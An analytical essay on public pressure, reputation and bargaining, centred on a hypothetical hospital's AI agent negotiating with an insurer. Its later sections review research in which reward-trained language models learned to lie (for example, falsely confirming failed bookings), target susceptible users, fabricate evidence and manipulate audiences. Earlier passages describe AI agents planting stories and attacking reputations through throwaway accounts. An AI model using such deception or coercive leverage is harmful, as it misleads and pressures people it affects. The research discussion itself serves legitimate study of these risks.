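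How far the insurer should believe the story depends on how much likelier the story is if the hospital really is stubborn. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, use the standard formula for updating a belief, Bayes' rule:

new belief = z × p / (z × p + (1 − z) × q)

where p is the probability of the news if the party is stubborn and q its probability if it isn't. To move a belief from 1% to 10%, p has to be 11 times q.

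Suppose such stories appear before 55% of negotiations with stubborn hospitals and 5% of those with ordinary ones. The story is then 11 times as likely when the hospital is stubborn, so an insurer that trusts the press should raise its belief that the hospital is stubborn to 10%. If the insurer suspects that half the hospitals of each type have an agent that will plant the story when it doesn't appear by itself, the probabilities become 77.5% and 52.5%, and its belief should rise only to about 1.5%. If every hospital had such an agent, the story would always appear and the insurer would learn nothing from it.

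In the model, even a 1.5% chance would make the insurer concede at once about a third of the time. Few negotiators can tell a 1% chance from a 1.5% chance, so this result is probably a quirk of the mathematics.

The insurer should therefore ask whether an ordinary hospital could have arranged the same talk. Forty posts by one agent count as at most one piece of evidence. A record of letting two contracts lapse is much better evidence, because the hospital lost money each time and an agent can't easily invent that record.

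Dilmé and Kolb returned to the chain store and let rivals receive some public news about its type in every period. If the chain is only pretending, the news tends to wear down its reputation as it accumulates. If fighting is costly enough, the chain can no longer deter every rival, however patient it is and however many towns remain. A bluff should be harder to keep up for a hospital whose accounts are public than for a private company.

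Honest news can hurt the side that looks tougher. When the hospital is believed to have a 10% chance of being stubborn, it expects 0.58. News that is equally likely to move that belief to 19% or to 1% would give the hospital 0.59 or 0.40, an average of about 0.49. So a party with a reputation for stubbornness may prefer silence to accurate reporting, and its agent would gain only from one-sided talk. In *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining* (Basak, 2024), better information about the stronger side also reduces the two sides' combined welfare, unless the information can reverse which side is stronger.

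Uncertainty about public opinion can also delay agreement. *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak, 2022) considers two political leaders, either of whom could suffer in a primary for compromising against public sentiment. They agree at once if both know which way sentiment leans, but even a small chance that they don't know is enough to produce a war of attrition. An agent that makes it harder to tell what the public wants could therefore prolong a dispute that clear polling would have ended.

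### Attacking the counterpart's reputation

If people say the insurer always gives in eventually, that affects how it bargains with the hospital, but saying that it refuses valid cancer claims affects its business with everyone else, including employers who have never used this hospital. The insurer may then raise its offer to stop the talk about refused claims, even if its beliefs about the hospital haven't changed.

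*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that brings in future business, made up of a score and the depth of the record behind it. In the paper's numerical example, the volume of business is the square root of the score times the depth. Halving the score then cuts business by about 29%, and an established firm loses more in absolute terms because it had more business to begin with.

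Damage to a reputation can cost far more than the disputed deal is worth. For example, a freelance translator who earns $40,000 a year might be owed $500 by a company whose agent is disputing the invoice. If she expects a run of bad reviews to cost her 5% of her income, or $2,000, she would rationally give up the $500 to prevent them, even if her work was perfect.

As with public anger, harm gives leverage only if a settlement would end it, so the attacking agent has to be able to stop, or to take back what it said. The translator also has to believe that the agent will stop. If the agent can open a new account next week and start again, the translator has little reason to believe its promise.

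By the chain-store logic, some targets can defend themselves by building a reputation for refusing. A large insurer that expects many such attacks has good reason to refuse the first few demands and accept the losses, to deter later attackers. The translator may face only one attacker in her career, so she gains nothing from a reputation for never paying.

### Can an AI agent hold a reputation?

Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. This definition doesn't require the player to be human, and researchers have already run experiments in which AI agents gossip about one another. A stubborn type of player, which Abreu and Gul call "irrational", may be easier to believe in when it is software, because an operator can create one with a single instruction.

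A reputation is useful only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, but an agent can keep its name while its prompt or underlying model changes. An insurer that watched the hospital's agent hold out last year has mostly learned about last year's instructions. It would do better to attach the reputation to the hospital, which chose those instructions and will choose the next ones.

If thousands of operators use the same commercial agent, a concession by one copy may reveal to every counterpart how the other copies will behave. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a single party that bargains with two others at once, where both can see any concession it makes. The single party never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and it does worse when its reputation for stubbornness lies between those of its two opponents. In that case, the weaker opponent gains. Copies that work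 for different operators could be in a worse position than this single party, since no copy has a reason to consider how its concession affects the others.

If the hospital's agent bargains dishonestly, insurers will distrust the hospital for years. But an agent that the hospital scores on only one contract has no reason to consider that loss, just as it would have no reason to consider the penalty for breaking a public promise.

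### When an identity is disposable

Gatta and colleagues ask when reputation alone can keep an agent honest if it can replace its identity. In each period of their model, the agent can work honestly, earning a fee f on each unit of business and choosing how much effort to put into quality. If it cheats instead, it takes a share θ of everything customers have entrusted to it, pays a re-entry cost, and continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity. A discount factor β measures how much the agent values next period's income relative to this period's.

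An agent with a better reputation has more future business to lose by cheating, but it also has more to steal. When reputations change very slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on one unit of business forever. In most of their simulations, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6, less than θ, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, but if β is 0.95, they are worth 1.2 and a better reputation makes cheating less tempting.

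A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can make reputation work as a restraint again. With β = 0.9 and a cost of 3% per period for tying up the money, their formula implies that a deposit of a fifth of the business handled is enough. Larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because each unit of business earns them less.

Easy re-entry makes cheating more attractive. Yet Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a cheat to restart under a new identity generally deters cheating more than letting it keep the old one. In their simulations, a new identity attracts only 1% of the business that a top agent gets, while a cheat that keeps its identity also keeps its long record. Much of the protection therefore comes from customers being slow to trust newcomers, and a market that gave new agents plenty of work would lose it. The model has accurate feedback and no fake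 reviews, and Gatta and colleagues propose testing it next on data from real agent markets.

Cheating in the model means taking customers' money, but the same comparison applies to an attack on someone else's reputation. A throwaway account has no business to lose, so if an attack ruins the account, its owner has to do little more than open another. The translator can't start again so easily, because her clients, qualifications and past reviews are all attached to her name. The matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked was also a named person. Two named firms that can damage each other have some reason for restraint, but the translator has no way to retaliate against an account its owner is happy to abandon.

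The attacker's account has no history, so readers have little reason to trust it. The attacker can compensate by using material that readers can check, such as real emails quoted selectively, or by using many accounts. Gatta and colleagues mention that one owner could run many identities to manipulate ratings, but they leave this out of their model.

An agent can use a lasting identity and disposable ones at the same time. The hospital's agent could negotiate in the hospital's name, which gives its demands weight, and attack the insurer through accounts that appear to belong to nurses. If nobody traces those accounts to the hospital, the attacks won't hurt its reputation. Registering agents would help only if the registration led back to the operator. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of feedback,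 but does not tie the agent to a person or company that anyone could hold responsible.

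## Evidence from human negotiators

The models show how public opinion could improve a deal, but not whether it does so for real negotiators. The record of human negotiations suggests whether there is a useful tactic for AI agents to find. It also affects what an agent predicts a public campaign will achieve, because AI agents learn from what people have written about their disputes.

Political scientists have tested whether the public punishes leaders who back down, because such punishment would make a public commitment binding. Sociologists have studied boycotts, in which outsiders pressure a company to give way.

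### Does the public punish an empty threat?

Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid threats they might have to withdraw, so there are few clean historical examples of that penalty. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments instead. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says that America will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to send troops but does nothing when the invasion continues. America stays out of the war in both versions, so any difference in the president's approval comes from the empty threat.

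In Tomz's experiment, backing down from a threat against an invader raised disapproval of the president by 16 percentage points. Tomz randomly varied details such as the invader's motive and military power. The penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation. Asked why they disapproved, 72% of respondents objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

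Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, ran a similar experiment online with 2,226 Americans and added a scenario in which the president promises to stay out of a conflict and then uses force. They also told some respondents that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed.

| What the president did | Approval with no reason given | Approval with "new information" |
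|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% | not tested |
| Threatened force, then did nothing | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, then used it | 53% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

Compared with a president who had stayed out from the start, the one who backed down did 22 points worse without a reason and 14 points better with one. A good reason also removed the whole penalty in an earlier experiment, reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz 2012). In that experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down because of new information and 33% approved of one who never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant.

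An excuse this effective would reduce k, the penalty rate in the earlier formula for a public demand, to zero. A hospital that had demanded a 9% rise could announce that new patient figures justified only 5%, and an insurer that expected this would not treat the 9% as binding. But the experiments probably overstate how well excuses work, because respondents read the new information as fact and nobody in the story disputed it. A nurses' union that had been counting on the 9% would dispute it publicly.

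It is also unclear how much people mind inconsistency in itself. In the 2014 survey by Levy and colleagues, a president who broke a promise to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who had threatened force and then used it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a replication from summer 2021 that again found a penalty for backing down but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

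### What the penalty is for

Some people who disapprove of an empty threat may dislike the threat more than the retreat. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the penalty for the threat a belligerence cost and the penalty for the retreat an inconsistency cost. The usual comparison between a president who backs down from a threat and one who stays out mixes the two costs, because the president who stayed out never threatened anyone. Kertzer and Brutger ran an experiment to separate them and concluded that earlier experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

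Only an inconsistency cost ties a negotiator's hands, since a leader who makes a threat incurs the belligerence cost whatever happens next.

The table above shows little sign of a belligerence cost, since 53% approved of a president who threatened force and used it, and 51% approved of one who stayed out. But an average can hide opposing reactions that cancel out. Kertzer and Brutger found that the penalties varied considerably with the leader's constituency. In later work, they found that hawks worry about the damage inconsistency does to a country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence. This gives a hospital that wants to bind itself another reason to make its promise to staff and not to patients.

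Trade disputes resemble contract talks more than wars do, and the public seems to bind leaders even less in them. *Trade Rage* describes an experiment in which a president threatens tariffs on a country that the United States has a trade deficit with, and then either imposes them or backs down. Americans penalised the president for making the threat, but they generally supported backing down. A trading partner who knew this would have little reason to think that the threat had committed the president to imposing the tariffs.

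It is also unclear what the surveys measure. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, and reports that Americans also gave lower ratings to foreign leaders who changed course. Concern for America's own reputation can't explain that. Any penalty for retreat is still an audience cost, whether or not it comes from concern about reputation. But mild disapproval of a fictional president is weak evidence that a real one would lose office.

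Public threats can also strengthen the other side's resolve. In *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion*, McManus (2024) considers a survey experiment by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager the strongest evidence so far that tough rhetoric can raise audience costs for the opponent. Americans in the experiment were harder on their own leader for giving ground when the adversary's language was more aggressive. The November post could backfire on the hospital in the same way if employers who pay for the insurer's plans read it as an attempt to push up their premiums and tell the insurer not to give in.

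### Why historians find so few cases

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that should have suited the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. The Suez crisis of 1956 fit those criteria most clearly, and they class it as a case in which a democratic leader backed down and the public did not punish him.

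One proposed reason is that leaders avoid limiting their own options. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a commitment the leader didn't already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them free to decide later what they had meant. They usually issued a plain ultimatum only when they already intended to fight.

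Snyder and Borghard also say that convincing evidence would be a public that opposed a war before the threat and then punished its leader for not starting one. They found no clear case. In 1898, for example, Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British public and powerful members of the cabinet were already furious when the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published hard-line diplomatic letters. Observers thought the letters had committed his government to its position, but the public and those cabinet members would have punished a retreat even if he had not published them.

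Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (Trachtenberg, 2012) examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs mattered in them. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) used a new dataset of military threats and found that democracies' threats were no more effective than others, although democratic leaders should face stronger audiences.

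Defenders of the theory reply that this is to be expected, because if the penalty is large, leaders make only threats that will succeed, and nobody observes the penalty. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but point out that the theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out a threat. Historians can then check how the public responded.

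Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around this problem by estimating each country's audience costs from a model in which leaders anticipate them. They found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because the costs commit it to standing firm and push its opponent to back down. Higher costs also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco expect the net effect to be more peace. The estimates depend on the assumption that leaders reason this way, which the historical critics dispute.

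It seems most likely that breaking a public promise carries a real penalty, but that the promise alone rarely creates it. The penalty is strongest where the public already wanted a hard line, and there a promise adds little to the existing constraint. Schelling's union officials are therefore a more interesting case than his governments. They changed what their members wanted before the talks began, so they did not depend on members punishing inconsistency for its own sake. An agent that wrote privately to a hospital's nurses about what the insurer could afford would be doing the same.

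### When companies give way

Activists who boycott a company try to make its position worse until it concedes, as the November post did to the insurer. They usually also promise to end the boycott if it does.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and also when their reputation or sales had already been falling. Media attention had more effect on companies whose reputation was in decline.

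The result about reputation is a little surprising, because established firms have more to lose in the model by Gatta and colleagues. The companies King studied behaved as if a bad story mattered most when it followed several others. Perhaps a company with a strong reputation expects people to forget one boycott, while a company in trouble fears that the story will confirm what customers already suspect. If so, an agent looking for leverage would do best to target a weakened company, which may not be the one with the most to lose.

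Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded. Public attention matters for companies too, because customers can't react to a dispute they haven't heard about.

King's evidence doesn't prove that media attention causes concessions. Journalists may cover a boycott because the company already looks likely to concede, or because the complaint is strong, and a strong complaint could win a concession without much coverage. Activists also probably prefer to target companies they expect to concede.

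### Disney and YouTube TV

In a contract dispute, both sides can appeal to the same customers. YouTube TV, Google's paid television service, had about ten million subscribers when its contract with Disney ran out on 30 October 2025. In the week before, Disney warned viewers that they could lose ESPN, ABC and its other channels, and sent them to a campaign website called Keep My Networks. YouTube told subscribers that Disney was threatening a blackout to force terms that would raise subscription prices, and promised them a $20 credit if the channels stayed off for an extended period. The two sides missed the deadline, and the channels disappeared that night.

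Both companies kept campaigning. Disney accused Google of using its size to undercut terms that other distributors had accepted. Before the 4 November elections, Disney publicly asked YouTube to restore ABC for the day so that people could follow the results. YouTube declined and publicly proposed restoring both ABC and ESPN while the talks continued. Each proposal was easy for the other side to reject but made it look unreasonable for doing so, like a bill that Congress writes to provoke a veto. The companies announced a new contract on 14 November, about two weeks after the blackout began.

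The campaigns' effect is hard to judge. They did not prevent the blackout. Neither company published the new fees, so outsiders can't tell whose terms improved, and because both sides campaigned, there is no side that stayed silent to compare them with. Subscribers who missed a football game would have been angry even without Disney's messages.

YouTube took that anger seriously enough to offer subscribers a credit, which would have cost about $200 million if everyone had claimed it. But YouTube also saved the fees it would have paid Disney while the channels were off. Disney lost those fees and the advertising revenue from YouTube TV's viewers. If the two companies' losses were similar, neither gained leverage, and they may have annoyed their ten million shared customers for two weeks with little benefit to either company.

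### When it pays, and what the record leaves out

This evidence suggests that public pressure works best on a counterpart that depends directly on the people who are angry. A television service whose customers can cancel this month is more exposed than an insurer whose plans employers choose once a year. The dispute also has to attract attention, and it helps if the counterpart's reputation is already weak. There is much less evidence that negotiators gain leverage by publicly committing to a position so that they can't easily back down, at least outside the survey experiments.

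The record of public disputes may still understate how much leverage the public provides. Suppose that 100 insurers each face a hospital that could campaign against them. Sixty fear a campaign and raise their offers in private. The other 40 refuse, the hospitals go public, and ten of those insurers then give in. Newspapers would report 40 campaigns, of which 25% succeeded. But a campaign, or the fear of one, improved the hospital's terms in 70 cases, and the public record would omit the 60 insurers that gave in most easily.

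Negotiators choose when to go public, so selection can also make the tactic look more effective than it is. Buxbaum's team found more public threats among prosperous hospitals, which might have got good terms anyway. Most of the hospitals in those disputes stayed in the insurer's network, but that could be because the insurer gave way, because the hospital did, or because the two sides were always going to sign at the last minute.

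Models learn mostly from the public part of this record, which contains many press releases, open letters and interviews with worried patients, but few private offers and hardly any final rates. A model trained on it could learn very well how a hospital attacks an insurer in public, but much less about whether the attack raised the rate.

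## Training experiments: when reward teaches a model to work on people

The public record doesn't show whether posting raised the final rate in a negotiation, but training can supply that information. If a developer runs thousands of simulated contract talks and scores the agent on the final rate, the scores will reflect any effect of posting. The agent could then learn to post from reward alone, without instruction and perhaps without reasoning about why it works.

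### What an agent needs in order to learn the tactic

Reward can teach an agent to influence outsiders only if their opinions affect the reward and the agent has an action that changes those opinions. The agent also has to try that action at least occasionally, and the training method has to credit the gain to that action, even if the gain comes much later.

A developer can check the first two conditions before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. For the hospital's agent, part of the diagram would be:

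the agent's post → patients' anger → the insurer's disagreement payoff → the contract rate

Another arrow would run from the agent's offers to the rate. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if influencing that variable would change its payoff, apart from its decision's other effects. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff. Patients' anger lies on such a path, so the diagram allows the agent an incentive to influence it.

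In the earlier example, the agent's best plan is to post, and the hospital gets 60. If the rest of that plan stayed the same but patients were only as angry as they would have been without the post, the hospital would get 50. The difference of 10 means the agent has an incentive to control patients' anger. If members could not leave the insurer and their complaints did not harm it, the hospital would get 50 either way. The agent would then have no such incentive, even if its posts happened to upset people.

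Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward when the user clicks. It may earn more by making the user more emotional and therefore easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. A developer could score the hospital's agent on the rate that an insurer would have accepted if patients' opinions had stayed the same. This rate would be hard to estimate because past rates already include concessions from insurers that feared a campaign.

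The diagram also rules out few agents, because almost any negotiator with a public account would have a path through public opinion. It shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether the agent will act on it.

### Delay, and knowing what worked

A post usually lowers the agent's reward at first and raises it later. Suppose it lowers reward by 1 unit immediately and raises it by 10 units after 20 rounds of talks. Many training methods multiply future reward by a discount factor for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, the later 10 units are worth 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6, when the agent posts. That is more than the 1 unit lost, so training should make posting more common. With a factor of 0.85, they are worth only about 0.4, so training should make posting rarer. The break-even factor is about 0.89. Two developers could therefore train agents on the same simulated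 hospital and get opposite behaviour because they used different discount factors, even though neither considered the public when choosing one.

Developers of language models often give a whole conversation one score at the end, without discounting. A gain that takes 20 rounds to arrive then counts at full value, but only if it arrives before the episode ends. The agent will also have taken dozens of other actions in the same episode, and a single score doesn't show which ones helped.

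Suppose a post raises the final rate by 10 on average, while other causes make rates vary with a standard deviation of 30. The agent would need about 36 episodes with a post before the average gain was twice its standard error. If it posts in 1% of episodes, that means 3,600 episodes. If the post angers patients only half the time, and the insurer responds to their anger only half the time, the average gain falls to 2.5. The agent would then need about 576 posts, or 57,600 episodes, to reach the same ratio. Real training faces the same problem of a small effect in noisy scores, even though it doesn't run significance tests. Each uncertain step between the post and the higher rate makes the tactic much harder to learn.

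### Recommender systems that changed their users

Researchers first studied this kind of learning in systems that recommend news or videos. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that such a system can improve its predictions either by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They also distinguished whether an incentive exists from whether the learner would ever find it. An incentive stays "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist.

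Their simplest test of this was a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, much as posting means giving something up now for a later gain. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have ignored the next round and never cooperated. Under ordinary training, agents almost always learned not to cooperate. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still ignored the future, but agents that happened to cooperate scored better and so were copied more. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common method, also ended up cooperating in three of five runs without this selection.

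So a low discount factor protects less than the arithmetic implies. A company that sells bargaining agents might train them on short episodes, then each quarter keep the versions whose clients got the best rates. Over a few years, this selection could favour agents that post, even if no single training run did.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which showing an article made a user more interested in similar ones and affected which users came back. Selecting among recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

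*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders on simulated users. One that maximised long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single spot, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. To judge which shifts were worrying, Carroll and colleagues estimated how preferences would have moved if the recommendations had been random, and penalised departures from that. By this measure the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. A similar baseline would suit the hospital, where patients' opinions after the talks could be compared with what they would have been under an agent that had no way to contact them.

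In both studies, the researchers decided how easily users would change. The results show that a learner will exploit malleable users, but they provide little evidence about how malleable real people are.

### Training on users' approval

Language models made the problem more concrete, because they can write anything to the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the failure tended to give bad ratings, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, the model learned to encourage users who described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, because they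 rated it well when it did.

The most important result was that even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible answers. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

These experiments bear on the third condition, that the agent must sometimes try the tactic. The model had already been through safety training, and the only exploration came from random variation in its answers. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. Small variations towards a better-rated answer were enough for training to build on. Training may build in the same way on a slightly resentful sentence about the insurer that a bargaining agent sometimes adds to a routine announcement.

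Mixing in safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of travelling instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). Similarly, a filter that removed false posts about an insurer might leave the hospital's agent posting true ones chosen to frighten people.

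Williams and colleagues also trained models over longer conversations of up to ten steps, which should in theory lead to more manipulation. They found no significant increase and attributed this to unstable training. So the difficulty of assigning credit for delayed gains was an obstacle, at least with 2024 methods.

Whether a model targets only the few susceptible users seems to depend on the information available to it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to comfort simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Other readers had already given a verdict on each post.

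The original model cleared about 34% of the people whom readers had found at fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised that share by 3 to 4 points. The share rose almost as much for people who asked the model to be honest (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). The model could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it was more willing to clear everyone. When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the one in Williams's experiment. It cleared at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became harder on the rest.

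For the hospital, this suggests that access to patient records would change the kind of campaign an agent learns to run. An agent that can write only public posts would tend to make all its posts angrier, and anyone reading the account might notice. An agent that can see which patients have complained before could send them alarming letters and send polite ones to everyone else, including the board.

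### *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience, whereas users who rate an assistant are not choosing between rivals. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

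For each item, the model wrote two versions, and a third model, playing 20 people with different personas, chose between the two. The personas came from a collection of character profiles and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two versions. Neither method requires the model to plan deception. If one pitch says that a watch case is made of silicone, and the audience prefers that pitch, the model trains on it whether or not the claim is true.

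El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the test outputs for five kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of outputs it flagged, with the relative change from before training in brackets.

| Harm and task | Model | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
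| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populism, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
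| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Most of the changes are for the worse, but several are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is still below Llama's starting rate. Llama's disinformation rate fell while its posts became more popular, so winning did not require invented facts.

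The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was, because most of its figures pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. For sales, it pairs Llama's 6.3% increase under rejection fine-tuning with the model's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing under text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes under text feedback with Qwen's 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism under rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures come from one model trained in one way. Comparing figures from the same run doesn't always make the harm look smaller, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26% under text feedback.

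The gains and harms are also in different units. The 6.3% gain is the margin above a tie, so the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests against the original. The 14.0% figure is a relative change in a rate of about 2%. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain, winning only 50.1% or 50.5% of contests, depending on the method.

The checks were narrow. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked only for numbers or statistics missing from the source. It would flag a post that changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80, but could miss an invented motive or quotation. It would probably pass a post claiming that an insurer "has already decided to abandon your children."

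Results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But election disinformation was unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

They also had real people judge the sales pitches Llama wrote after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it had won with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. It is still useful evidence that skill learned on a simulated audience can carry over to people. El and Zou did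 not run the same check for speeches or social media posts, which are closer to what a hospital's agent would write.

### Rewarding a change of mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that rewarded a model directly for changing a simulated juror's belief. The experiment used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince the juror, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was essentially the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

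Training made the smaller of two models much more persuasive with a juror who began at a probability of 10%. The model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a man killed during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. Sound tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

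Some of this was probably not deliberate. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising their own fabrications, and they were even worse at it when asked mid-trial. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to spot fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but their use of bad tactics hardly changed.

Penalising the bad tactics worked better and cut their number by more than half, but the models then gained far less persuasiveness from training. Threats and other coercive tactics declined more than distortions did. The same model that assigned the penalties also counted the bad tactics afterwards, so part of the measured decline could come from wording that it failed to flag.

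In the hospital's case, a penalty of this kind would miss a truthful post to patients that was meant to coerce the insurer, because the penalty applies to what a message does to its reader.

### The missing third party

In all of these experiments, the people whom the model influences also decide its reward, so they are judges in the sense used earlier. The user gives the rating, the voter picks the candidate and the juror reports a belief. The candidate in the election task of *Moloch's Bargain* has an opponent, but the opponent has nothing to concede, so the two are not bargaining. To learn leverage, a model would have to influence one party and get its reward from what another party does in response.

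Experiments that train negotiators have the opposite gap, because they include no third party to influence. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller bargains with a fixed buyer over contracts with seven to ten terms, for up to 12 rounds. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models learned to hide their limits, open with aggressive offers and concede slowly. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and more than doubled the gains of much larger models. These agents learned to influence their counterparts, but they had no chance to appeal to the public, so the fact that they didn't is not evidence of restraint.

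Financial markets offer a partial parallel, because a trader can profit from the reactions of people it never deals with directly. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) considers markets in which a trader can start and finish with no holdings and still make money because its trades moved the price. But such an agent influences others by buying and selling, which it has to do anyway, whereas the hospital's agent would have to discover that a message to patients can affect a contract.

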